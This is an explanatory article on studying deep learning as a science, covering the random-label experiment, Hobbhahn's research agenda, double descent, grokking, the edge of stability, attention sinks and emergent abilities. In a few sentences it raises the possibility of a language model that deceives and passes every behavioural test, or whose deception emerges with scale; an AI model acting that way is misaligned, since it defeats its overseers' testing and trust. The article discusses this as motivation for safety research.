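# How to study a phenomenon in deep learning: from first observation to a testable hypothesis

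## What does it mean to study deep learning as a science?

In deep learning, a program called a neural network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers choose the network's structure and training procedure, but they do not write the computation that results, and trained networks regularly do things that their makers did not expect. Studying deep learning as a science means trying to explain such behaviour through observation and controlled experiment, roughly as a biologist studies an organism. The unit of study is the phenomenon, meaning a regular behaviour of trained networks, or of training itself, that researchers can isolate and reproduce and that existing understanding did not predict. In grokking, for example, a network reaches good accuracy on new examples long after it has reached near-perfect accuracy on its training examples.

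In *Science of Deep Learning* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn described this kind of research as a cycle in which a researcher picks a phenomenon, maps the conditions under which it occurs, finds the mechanism behind it, states a hypothesis, then tests and refines it. One small network is enough to introduce the vocabulary needed to follow this cycle, called "the loop" for short.

### The parts of a training run

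In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". The input to their smallest network is a photograph of 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 2,352 numbers in total. Each of the network's 512 hidden units has a separate weight for each of these numbers. The unit multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. Ten output units, one per class, then compute weighted sums of the 512 results, and the class with the largest sum is the network's output.

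The weights and constants are the network's parameters. The hidden layer has 2,352 × 512 weights and 512 constants, and the output layer has 512 × 10 weights and 10 constants, for a total of 1,209,866 parameters. The numbers that the hidden units produce for a given photograph are called activations. Activations differ from photograph to photograph, while the parameters are fixed after training.

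Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The usual loss for classification converts the ten sums into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, and one that is both certain and right has a loss of zero. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. For each parameter *w* it computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss *L* changes as *w* changes, and moves *w* a little in the opposite direction:

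new *w* = *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The factor η is the learning rate. In practice, researchers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step because computing it on the full training set would take too long. One pass through the whole set is an epoch.

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training. For the example network, Zhang and colleagues started the learning rate at 0.01, multiplied it by 0.95 every epoch, and set the momentum to 0.9, so each step carried over nine tenths of the previous one. The number of hidden units is also a hyperparameter. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the photographs. Two runs with the same hyperparameters and different seeds end with different parameters and usually with slightly different accuracies. A checkpoint is a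 copy of the parameters saved at one moment in training. A researcher can search a series of checkpoints for the point at which a behaviour appeared.

The example network ended with 100% accuracy on its 50,000 training photographs and 50.51% on 10,000 photographs it had not trained on. Guessing would give 10%. A network that does well on new examples generalises, and the difference between its accuracy on training examples and new ones is the generalisation gap. When the researchers added weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, test accuracy was 50.39%. That drop of 0.12 points is too small to interpret, because a test set of 10,000 photographs leaves an uncertainty of about half a point on each figure, and the published table gives only one figure per setting, without showing how much results vary between random seeds.

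### Scores, theorems and experiments

Much research in deep learning aims to raise a test score. A small version of Inception, also trained without weight decay, scored 85.75% on the same photographs. Inception is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. Training on randomly cropped copies of the photographs raised the score to 89.31%. Someone who needs a good classifier can stop there, but the higher score doesn't show why cropping helped.

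Other researchers prove theorems about simplified models. Zhang and colleagues also did this, proving that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples made of *d* numbers each. For the CIFAR10 training set, that comes to 102,352 parameters, less than a tenth as many as the example network has. They built the network by hand. They reduced each photograph to one number by projecting it along a fixed direction, and sorted the photographs by that number. They then gave each photograph a hidden unit with a threshold between the previous photograph's number and its own. The first photograph activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on, so the output weights can be set one at a time until every label is correct.

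The result is exact, but the construction behind it differs from networks used in practice. It needs 50,000 hidden units that all project the photographs onto the same direction, and it does not use gradient descent. The theorem does not settle whether a network with 512 hidden units will memorise arbitrary labels under ordinary training. Finding out requires training the network in a controlled experiment, in which the researcher changes one thing, holds everything else fixed, and chooses the change so that rival explanations predict different outcomes.

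### The random-label experiment

The example network has about 24 parameters for every training photograph. A model that large could memorise its training set and then only guess on new data. Yet networks of this kind generalise, and before 2016 researchers usually explained this by either the model family or regularisation. The first explanation was that the functions a given design can effectively reach are simple enough that a good fit to the training data carries over to new data. The second was that regularisers constrain an overlarge model. Examples are weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) and data augmentation (training on cropped or otherwise altered images).

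Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a random one that stayed fixed for the whole run, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "ship". They left the architecture, size, optimiser and hyperparameters unchanged. Training did not stall, even though random labels contain nothing to learn that could help on new photographs. The table gives the results without data augmentation or weight decay; with true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

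| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (an older convolutional design) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

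Even the smallest network memorised all but about 330 of 50,000 random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. When the researchers corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, while test error rose steadily towards chance as that fraction grew. The networks also fitted the training set when the researchers scrambled the pixels or replaced the images with noise. On ImageNet, with nearly 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

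The result bears on explanations through a simple piece of logic. If an explanation of the small generalisation gap refers only to the architecture, its size or the optimiser, it applies equally to the run with true labels and the run with random ones. But the gap was about 14 points for Inception in the first case and about 90 in the second. The same point holds for formal measures of complexity. Rademacher complexity, a standard one, is defined for a class *H* of functions and a set of *n* examples as

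R = E[ max over *h* in *H* of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ) ]

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin. It measures how well the best function in the class can match pure noise. A value near zero would guarantee a small gap. Networks that fit random labels perfectly should have a value close to 1, and at that value the guarantee is empty. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) puts the argument the other way round: had the effective model class been simple, random labels would have shown up as high training error, and they did not.

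Regularisation was a somewhat better explanation for generalisation, but still an inadequate one. With every regulariser off, Inception's test accuracy on ImageNet fell substantially, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but remained far above the 0.1% expected by chance. With dropout and weight decay on, it still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. The small AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR10, so a regulariser can prevent memorisation in some networks. But the same AlexNet scored 76.07% on true labels without weight decay and 77.36% with it, so this result does not support the general claim that regularisation explains generalisation.

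The experiment did not provide a replacement explanation. Zhang and colleagues considered one candidate, that a small norm, meaning a small overall size of the parameters, might be what makes a solution generalise. In linear models with more parameters than examples, infinitely many solutions fit the data exactly, and stochastic gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. They tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An exact fit to the raw pixels had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform raised the norm to 390 but lowered the error to 0.6%, although the error should have risen if small norm explained generalisation. They concluded that minimum norm explains only a small part of generalisation.

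### Where the programme came from

Yarin Gal called for this style of work before the experiment was run, in *The Science of Deep Learning* (December 2015). He compared the field to people who make fire by rubbing sticks together, who can get a hotter fire by trying different woods without learning why friction produces heat. Gal proposed treating tools that work for unknown reasons as natural phenomena, by forming a hypothesis about the tool, deriving predictions, testing them, and revising the hypothesis. His example was dropout, which he and his collaborators had explained through Bayesian probability theory. The explanation implied that a certain procedure would yield a measure of the network's uncertainty, and they tested whether it did.

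Gal thought that the field had neglected falsification in particular, which he distinguished from merely getting a negative result. For example, someone had recently found that batch normalisation, a popular training aid, fails in certain networks, but this finding didn't test a hypothesis, so there was nothing to reject or amend. To falsify a hypothesis, a researcher starts from a prediction and designs the experiment most likely to prove it wrong. Gal ended by posting a draft paper on dropout in recurrent networks and inviting readers to propose experiments that could refute it. He also thought deep learning had an advantage over physics, because one person can go through the entire cycle of theory and experiment in a day, while in physics each takes years of training.

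In 2019 the International Conference on Machine Learning hosted a workshop, *Identifying and Understanding Deep Learning Phenomena*, whose organisers asked for work that isolates phenomena in networks, describes them quantitatively, and then replicates or falsifies them. They wanted common beliefs, such as "sharp local minima do not generalize well", stated in a form that somebody could measure. Samy Bengio, a co-author of the random-label paper, was among the organisers, and Chiyuan Zhang gave a talk. *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (Forde and Paganini, 2019) argued that, by the standards of physics, machine learning still lacked hypothesis formulation, hypothesis testing, and estimates of statistical and systematic uncertainty. The table above also lacks such estimates, since it gives only a single figure per setting.

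Hobbhahn came to the subject from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. He reasoned that most ways in which advanced AI might go wrong would be easier to fix if people understood the systems and the process that creates them. In *Science of Deep Learning*, he said that he did not coin the phrase and that many researchers were already working on parts of the agenda. In the longer document behind the post, *Marius’ alignment agenda*, he traced much of the material to a chat with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, but warned readers not to judge Shah's agenda by his version of it. He added that the more he thought about his plan, the more it resembled that of Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into the internal workings of networks. Commenters on the post disagreed over whether the work was a good use of alignment researchers' time.

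Academic work continued separately with a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024, *Scientific Methods for Understanding Neural Networks*. Its organisers presented controlled experiments as a complement to mathematical theory, whose theorems had so far covered only heavily simplified settings. Zico Kolter gave a keynote titled "Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy". A second edition, the *Workshop on Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning*, took place at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026. Its organisers repeated the 2024 description of the approach as "largely underexplored".

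### Hobbhahn's eight steps

The stated aim of Hobbhahn's agenda is a precise hypothesis about a phenomenon. The hypothesis need not be mathematical, but two people must be able to agree on an experiment that would count for or against it. He gave the steps as a rough outline and expected the details to vary by project.

1. **Pick a phenomenon.** His candidates were grokking; the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have trained to similar accuracy alone; adversarial examples, inputs with slight alterations that make a network err; and the appearance of two-digit addition in large language models. Relevance to safety is a bonus, and early on the exact choice matters less than the gain in general understanding.
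2. **Map its high-level features.** Find out which networks show the phenomenon, in which parts, and when during training. This usually means retraining under different hyperparameters and sizes while tracking a summary measure, for instance the loss on held-out data to see when grokking starts.
3. **Zoom in.** Look at individual neurons and activations, often with the tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations by which a trained network produces its behaviour. In the best case the researcher can say that a particular circuit, a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation, does addition.
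4. **Form a testable hypothesis.** It may concern training ("when X happens, we will see more of this") or a component. If a circuit seems to respond to animals, one can ask whether it also responds to the phrase "cuckoo clock", which contains a bird's name and refers to no animal.
5. **Test and refine.** Attack the hypothesis from several sides, look for corner cases and propose rival explanations. Revise it and repeat until confident.
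6. **Generalise.** Make a bolder claim that the narrow hypothesis might or might not imply, work out why the two could be connected, and turn the bolder claim into a new testable hypothesis. Hobbhahn wanted the middle part because it forces researchers to build a mechanistic picture of how deep learning works.
7. **Iterate.** Go through the steps again with new phenomena and settings until the returns diminish.
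8. **Get fast and automate.** The goal is for one person with automated tools to understand an important component of a network in less than 24 hours.

"Understanding" has no clear endpoint, so he also listed questions for checking progress. Can a researcher predict before training, from size, hyperparameters, data and compute alone, whether a network will learn some property? Can she tell from its circuits that it has learned two-digit addition before anyone runs the benchmark? Can she locate the part of a network responsible for a task with only ten prompts, or find and explain the "car circuit" of a language model within an hour? These questions test prediction or speed, so they are harder to satisfy with a plausible explanation given afterwards.

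Hobbhahn later added a note at the top of the document that he now had a more specific agenda at Apollo, the AI safety organisation he had joined, and that readers should not assume he still stood behind every claim. He introduced the steps as a clear statement of a practice that was common at the time, and they are best read that way.

Jamie Simon, a researcher at the company Imbue and the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-organiser of the 2026 workshop, shortens the method much further, to two steps: figure something out, and check that it is not wrong. Most of Hobbhahn's list falls under the first step, and his fifth step is the second. The short version is less useful to a beginner wondering what to do about a strange training curve, but it covers more of the good work. Zhang and colleagues never examined a neuron or a circuit, so their experiment skips Hobbhahn's third step.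 They took an explanation that people already believed, worked out what it implied for random labels, and trained the networks. Simon also works on theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is already emerging.

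## Which phenomena are worth studying?

Hobbhahn's first step leaves the choice of phenomenon open, because he cared more about general understanding than about which one was picked. His preference for safety mainly led him to rule topics out, such as the difference between plain gradient descent and Adam, a popular variant. He thought this was only vaguely related to alignment, and plenty of people already worked on it. He was more interested in what training on human feedback changes inside a language model, and in whether anyone can predict a capability such as deception. A deceptive model might pass every test of its behaviour, so he wanted ways to anticipate deception that do not depend on testing.

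Researchers outside alignment have proposed stricter criteria. They disagree most visibly over double descent, which some see as a great mystery of the field and others see as a property of ordinary regression.

### Double descent

Suppose someone fits a curve to 20 noisy measurements. A straight line has two parameters and may miss a real bend in the data. A polynomial with 20 parameters can pass through every point, noise included, but usually swings widely between them. Statisticians describe this choice as a trade-off between bias, the error that remains because the model is too rigid, and variance, how much the fitted curve would change with a new set of measurements. As the number of parameters grows, bias falls and variance rises, so the error on new data first falls and then climbs, tracing a U.

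Double descent is a second fall in test error, to the right of the U-shaped curve, that often occurs when a model gains more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named the effect in 2019 and showed it in random forests, random-feature models and small neural networks. But Opper and colleagues had already described it in 1989, as Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*.

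A linear model is enough to explain it. Given *n* training examples, each described by *d* numbers called features, we look for *d* weights that turn the features into the correct answers. When *d* is smaller than *n*, there is usually no exact solution, so training finds the closest fit. When *d* equals *n*, there is normally exactly one solution, which fits the noise exactly even if that requires very large weights. When *d* exceeds *n*, gradient descent started from zero converges to the smallest-norm solution mentioned earlier. Each extra feature allows more exact solutions, so this smallest norm can only shrink or stay the same.

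The effect appears even with a single training example. Suppose the correct answer is 1, and each feature equals the correct answer plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With no features, the model can only predict 0, and its squared error on a new example with the same correct answer is 1. With one feature, it must fit the training example exactly. If noise brings that feature down to 0.1, the weight has to be 10, and the prediction for a new example whose feature is 1.5 is 15. With 100 features, the weights in the smallest-norm solution average about 1/200, most of the noise cancels out, and the prediction is about 0.5, for a squared error of about 0.25. This case shows the peak and the second descent, but not the first descent, which takes place while there are fewer features than examples.

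Wilson shows the same pattern in an 18-layer convolutional network as its layers get wider, and tracks it with a quantity called effective dimensionality:

N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and measure how strongly the loss curves in different directions. The constant α sets the scale. A strongly curved direction adds almost 1 to the sum and a flat one almost 0, so N roughly counts the directions in which the data determine the parameters. In both the network and a linear model, N rose until the model could fit the training data, then fell along with the test error. Wilson's explanation is that wider networks have far more flat solutions among their exact fits, so training is more likely to find one. He grants that other factors also influence generalisation and that measured flatness depends on how one parameterises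 the model.

### The case that there is little mystery

Wilson argues that double descent, the success of models with more parameters than examples, and the ability to fit noise yet still generalise are not unique to neural networks or especially mysterious. Wilson says that deep learning "never did" require rethinking generalisation, contrary to the claim in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper.

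Wilson's main example is a polynomial of order 150, with weights *w*ⱼ on the powers *x*ʲ. Its training loss includes a penalty, Σ γʲ*w*ⱼ² with γ greater than 1, that penalizes weights on higher powers more heavily. Given points on a straight line, the polynomial fits the line, because the low powers are sufficient and lightly penalized. Given pure noise, it uses the heavily penalized high powers and fits the noise perfectly. Networks did much the same with true and random labels. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost anything, but training favors the simplest of the functions that fit.

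The mathematics behind the argument is also old. For classification, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(*h*) + log 1/δ) / 2*n*]

where P(*h*) is a weight that one assigns to each possible model *h* before looking at the data. If shorter descriptions get exponentially more weight, log 1/P(*h*) is roughly the number of bits in the compressed model times log 2. With the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR10 and δ = 0.05, a guaranteed gap of 10 percentage points requires a model that compresses to about 1,400 bits. The smallest network in the random-label experiment has about 39 million bits of raw parameters, at 32 bits each. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels needs, on average, at least as many bits as the labels themselves, about 166,000, and the bound then exceeds 100% error. So the formula separates the two runs, as Rademacher complexity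 could not. The requirement is severe, but Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues that guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of parameters.

The bound guarantees that a network generalises if it fits the data and compresses well, but it does not explain why gradient descent finds compressible networks. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. Simon and colleagues accept the bias towards simple functions as an important principle, then ask how the architecture, the data and the training process produce it. Wilson does find some features of deep learning distinctive, such as mode connectivity, the existence of low-loss paths between separately trained solutions. Before choosing a phenomenon to study, a researcher would do well to check whether linear regression or a polynomial shows it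 too.

### Edge cases and prime numbers

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) gives less weight to whether a phenomenon is surprising than to whether people who train models for real use encounter it. The paper uses the term "edge case" for a phenomenon that challenges intuition but rarely appears in practical applications, and applies it to double descent, grokking and lottery tickets. Researchers have put a lot of effort into these topics. By June 2025, the three papers that introduced them had 7,272 citations in total, and 149 papers at NeurIPS 2024 mentioned at least one of the phenomena by name.

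The evidence for calling them edge cases is stronger for some than for others. Double descent depends on plotting error against parameter count, and suitable regularisation, which practitioners use routinely, should remove the peak. Scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally don't show a peak, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. As Wilson notes, large language models often do not have more parameters than training data points, so a scaling study may never reach the region where a peak would occur.

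Grokking shows up mostly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. Researchers have induced it on other kinds of data by starting training with greatly enlarged parameters, but attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed when Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote their paper. It also looks less abrupt in plots of loss than in plots of accuracy. Lottery tickets seem to exist widely, but the original way to find one starts by training the full network, which defeats the purpose of saving computation. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should work on it as a research area, although he thought the field could still learn from the paper about how to do science.

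Jeffares and van der Schaar do not want researchers to abandon these topics. Even a narrow explanation may help someone fix a phenomenon that causes trouble in practice, but an edge case needs no fixing, so its explanation has to teach something beyond the case itself. Double descent did this by challenging the bias-variance trade-off, which predicts a U-shaped test error curve. An engineer who trusts that curve stops enlarging a model when its test error starts to rise, but might keep going after learning that the error can fall again.

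To illustrate the kind of explanation they oppose, they made one up. They rounded every parameter in a network to the nearest whole number, counted the primes, and plotted the count for one standard example of double descent and one of grokking, averaging over ten seeds. In both cases the number of primes tracked test performance, even though computing it doesn't require the test labels. They also supplied a mock mechanism, in which training favours prime-valued weights because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data.

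The real cause is a confound, the size of the parameters. In the grokking example, most parameters start close enough to zero that they round to 0, which isn't prime. A parameter has to reach about 1.5 before it rounds to 2, the first prime. Parameters grow later in training, around the time that test accuracy rises, so the number of primes grows too. In the double descent example, larger networks also have more parameters to count.

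A simple intervention would refute the theory. In the one-hidden-layer network described earlier, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and constant by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, leaves every output unchanged. The prime count changes, so it cannot be what makes the network generalise. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that even an explanation based on parameter size might not be useful. A complete record of every activation and update in a training run would also account for whatever the network did, but nobody would learn a general principle from it.

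### How well the argument holds up

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that curiosity alone seldom drives deep learning research, anticipating the objection that it is reason enough to do research. They cite a survey by Birhane and colleagues in which 96% of machine-learning papers invoked performance as a value and over half claimed real-world relevance. These figures describe how researchers justify their work, which is weak evidence about what they ought to study. Simon and colleagues give nearly opposite advice, warning that tacking an engineering benefit onto a scientific paper usually dilutes the science without much effect on practice.

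Others might say that this position isn't new, because good researchers already study edge cases for their wider implications. Jeffares and van der Schaar concede that some do, but find that typical papers don't follow the practices this aim would imply. They admit that this judgement is subjective, and they don't systematically count how many papers fall short.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can tell in advance which explanations will turn out useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar respond that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that funders and researchers make such estimates all the time. This is reasonable, but they give no evidence of how accurate the estimates are, and their own examples suggest that usefulness is hard to predict. Work on grokking led to a more numerically stable version of softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into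 probabilities, and ideas from lottery tickets contributed to methods for compressing models. Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves say that much of the practical value came as a by-product. These projects would have been hard to rank correctly at the start, so a researcher should probably use expected usefulness to rule out the worst candidates and for little else.

New evidence could also show that a phenomenon is more than an edge case, and grokking is the most likely candidate. Jeffares and van der Schaar already mention studies in which robustness to adversarial examples, or performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, kept improving after ordinary validation performance had levelled off. Claims of grokking in large-scale pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a huge amount of text, need careful reading. These models see much of their text only once or a few times and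 do not reach near-perfect training accuracy, so a late rise in some test score resembles grokking but doesn't meet its usual definition. If the effect proved common, even a narrow explanation of it might be worth having, though this would not affect the case against theories like the prime count.

### Looking for laws

Simon and colleagues choose phenomena for their regularity. They expect the theory of deep learning to become a "learning mechanics", a mathematical account of how aggregate quantities, such as the loss, change during training. Physics describes a gas in a similar way, without following each molecule. They therefore look for measurements that obey simple equations and for behaviour that recurs across very different systems. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, so an explanation cannot depend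 on the details of any one architecture.

They acknowledge how selective this search has to be. Most aggregate measurements do not follow a simple law, or at least not until someone plots them against the right quantity. Apparent similarities between the internal representations of different networks depend heavily on how similarity is measured. They also expect their theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of the cases they care about.

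One of their best examples is the edge of stability. It concerns sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the curvature of the loss in its most strongly curved direction. To see why sharpness matters, consider a loss with a single parameter *w* and constant curvature λ, so that *L* = ½λ*w*². The gradient is λ*w*, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

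new *w* = (1 − ηλ) · *w*

At a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature λ of 19, each step multiplies *w* by −0.9, so *w* jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer to it. At a curvature of 21, each step multiplies *w* by −1.1, and the jumps grow without limit. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, which is 20 here.

This calculation suggests that training should fail once the sharpness passes 2/η. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR10 at a range of learning rates, using full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. The sharpness climbed to 2/η and then hovered at or just above it. Training continued, and the loss still fell over longer stretches.

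The curvature of a real network's loss varies, and this keeps training from diverging. Let *u* be the position along the sharp direction and let the curvature depend on a second parameter *v*, so that *L* = ½λ(*v*)*u*². The gradient with respect to *v* is ½λ′(*v*)*u*², where λ′ is the rate at which the curvature changes with *v*. Gradient descent therefore moves *v* towards lower curvature, and does so faster as the oscillation in *u* grows. Once the curvature falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies down, the usual rise in sharpness resumes, and the cycle repeats. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out a general version of this mechanism in 2022. Simon and colleagues report that a 2025 follow-up by Cohen and colleagues models the averaged path of training as a smooth flow with a penalty on curvature, and that its predictions closely match experiments on realistic networks.

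Unlike the prime count, this law predicts a number before the experiment starts. If someone halves the learning rate, the plateau should double, and a single run could contradict that prediction. However, the theory is incomplete for the small batches used in most practical training. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks, or a settled account of how it affects generalisation. The favourable assessment also comes partly from Cohen, who co-wrote the review.

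Whether a few such laws amount to a science depends on how widely they apply. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen takes gravity as the standard, because the same theory covers a falling object on Earth and the orbit of the Moon. He finds relatively few theories in deep learning that extrapolate reliably to very different settings. The edge of stability holds across several architectures and optimisers, so it applies more widely than most explanations of single phenomena, but it still falls far short of that standard.

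### Is this a good use of safety researchers' time?

A phenomenon can be lawful and widespread but still a poor choice for someone who wants to make AI safe. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post called the whole agenda one of the least impactful things an alignment researcher could do, though they invited others to persuade them otherwise. They ranked it below mechanistic interpretability and studying trained systems for alignment failures.

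The commenter argued that the problem is not neglected, because several academic fields and everyone trying to build better models already want to know why machine learning works. They also doubted that it was tractable, since none of those fields had resolved it. Finally, they saw no clear reason why an insight into stochastic gradient descent would not directly help people build more capable systems. For example, a researcher might discover that only certain parts of a model component matter, remove the rest, scale up the model and get better performance. The commenter wanted an argument that the safety gains outweigh the capability gains, but did not conclude that such work is harmful overall.

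Another commenter strongly disagreed about whether the field is neglected, arguing that gradient descent works so well that few people try to understand the resulting models, leaving many easy discoveries to be made. The critic answered that this was true of interpretability, but that the "science of deep learning" covers far more. The other commenter thought the two were hard to separate because the biases of the training process affect how interpretable a network is. A further reply agreed that some of the work could advance capabilities and called for caution, but said that answering which concepts networks learn, and when, requires a better understanding of the whole training pipeline.

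Hobbhahn himself listed neglect and slow progress among the reasons for doubt. On balance, he thought the work would help alignment more than capabilities. He also thought alignment researchers could still contribute to the crowded academic literature. Papers on topics such as double descent rarely discuss safety, so an alignment researcher could take the finished technical work and add what he called "the last 10%".

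The objections apply more strongly to some phenomena than to others. On tractability, Simon and colleagues point out that deep learning's practical success is recent and that many more researchers now work on it, but the larger number of researchers makes the topic less neglected. Their kind of research is the most open to the worry about capabilities. It has produced a method for tuning the learning rate on a small network and reusing it on a much larger one, which lowers costs for every developer, careful or not. A harmful behaviour in widely used models is less open to all these objections, provided that few others are studying it. It is also not an edge case, so by Jeffares and van der Schaar's reasoning, even a narrow explanation of it could be valuable.

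### Questions to ask before choosing

Jeffares and van der Schaar end their paper with a checklist for researchers. Several of the questions below come from it, and the others follow from the disputes above.

- What are the simplest and the most complex settings in which anyone has seen the phenomenon? A wide range makes it less likely that the effect belongs to one dataset or one piece of code.
- How artificial are the conditions needed to produce it? Having to inflate the starting parameters, as with grokking on some data, is a warning sign.
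- Does a linear model or a polynomial behave the same way? If so, the simpler model is a better place to look for the cause, and existing theory may already cover it.
- Which general belief would have to change if the phenomenon is real? Double descent had a clear answer in the bias-variance trade-off.
- Does the effect survive a change of metric? A jump in accuracy may be a gradual improvement in the loss.
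- Could an explanation predict a number, or at least a direction of change, in a setting that nobody has tried yet?
- Who else is working on it, and who would benefit most from the answer? This matters especially to researchers who choose topics for the sake of safety.
- How cheaply can a researcher find out that the choice was a bad one? Edge cases do well here, because they usually run on modest hardware and require little beyond textbook knowledge. Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to try a few problems before going deep into one, and say that most of them did so themselves.

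## How do you find out when and where a phenomenon occurs?

After picking a phenomenon, a researcher maps the conditions under which it appears and those under which it doesn't. This can rule out explanations before anyone looks inside a network. For instance, if a behaviour appears without weight decay, weight decay cannot be a necessary cause of it.

The researcher first writes an operational definition, which gives a measurement and a threshold for deciding whether the phenomenon is present. She then lists the factors that might matter, usually architecture, size, data, optimiser, regularisation and training time. Next she runs a sweep, a planned set of training runs that varies some of these factors and holds the rest fixed. She saves checkpoints during training, and records the runs where the phenomenon was absent as carefully as those where it was present.

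In *Marius’ alignment agenda*, Hobbhahn sketched how to find the conditions under which language models suddenly become able to add two-digit numbers as they grow. He asked whether the cause is more parameters, more computation or more data and, if it is parameters, whether they must come from extra attention heads, wider layers or more layers. He also asked how sudden the change is. Researchers often compare a model with one ten times larger, and from those two points alone you can't tell a steady improvement from a sudden one.

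### Deciding what counts

Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that grokking has no strict definition. Researchers consider a run more grokking-like when the delay is longer, when training accuracy is closer to perfect, and when test accuracy rises more abruptly. Two people could accept these criteria and still disagree about whether a particular run counts as grokking. They would agree if the definition set exact thresholds, even arbitrary ones. For example, it could require test accuracy to take at least ten times as many steps to reach 95% as training accuracy takes to reach 99%.

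The attention sink has a published definition of this kind. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, and outputs a weighted average of information from them. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues noticed that many heads put a large share of their weight on the first token of a text, even when that token carries no useful meaning. They called this phenomenon an attention sink.

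Their evidence was pictures of attention weights, which are hard to compare across a model with hundreds of heads. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned the idea into a number. For each head they computed

α = (1/*T*) Σᵢ *A*ᵢ₁

where *A*ᵢ₁ is the weight that the token at position *i* puts on the first token, and *T* is the number of tokens in the text. A head has a sink if α is above 0.3, and a model's score is the percentage of its heads that have one. If a head spread its weight evenly, the first token would receive 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second token, 1/3 from the third and so on, which averages about 0.07 over 64 tokens. The threshold is therefore about four times what even attention would produce.

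Gu and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose the threshold. They settled on 0.3 because it is strict and makes the score less sensitive to the length of the text. The score still tends to be lower for longer texts, so they used 64 tokens throughout. Sink percentages measured on longer texts probably won't match theirs.

### When the metric creates the phenomenon

A precise definition can still mislead if the metric behind it makes a gradual change look sudden. The best-known dispute about this concerns emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They catalogued 137 examples. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a case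 from Ganguli and colleagues in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on three-digit addition, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%, although the overall test loss fell smoothly with scale. Hobbhahn considered such jumps important for safety because deception might also "just emerge" in a larger model.

Simple arithmetic can produce a similar curve. Suppose that a correct answer has five tokens, that a model gets each token right with probability *p* independently of the others, and that only a perfect answer earns a point. The expected score is *p*⁵:

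| Accuracy per token | Score on whole answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 59% |

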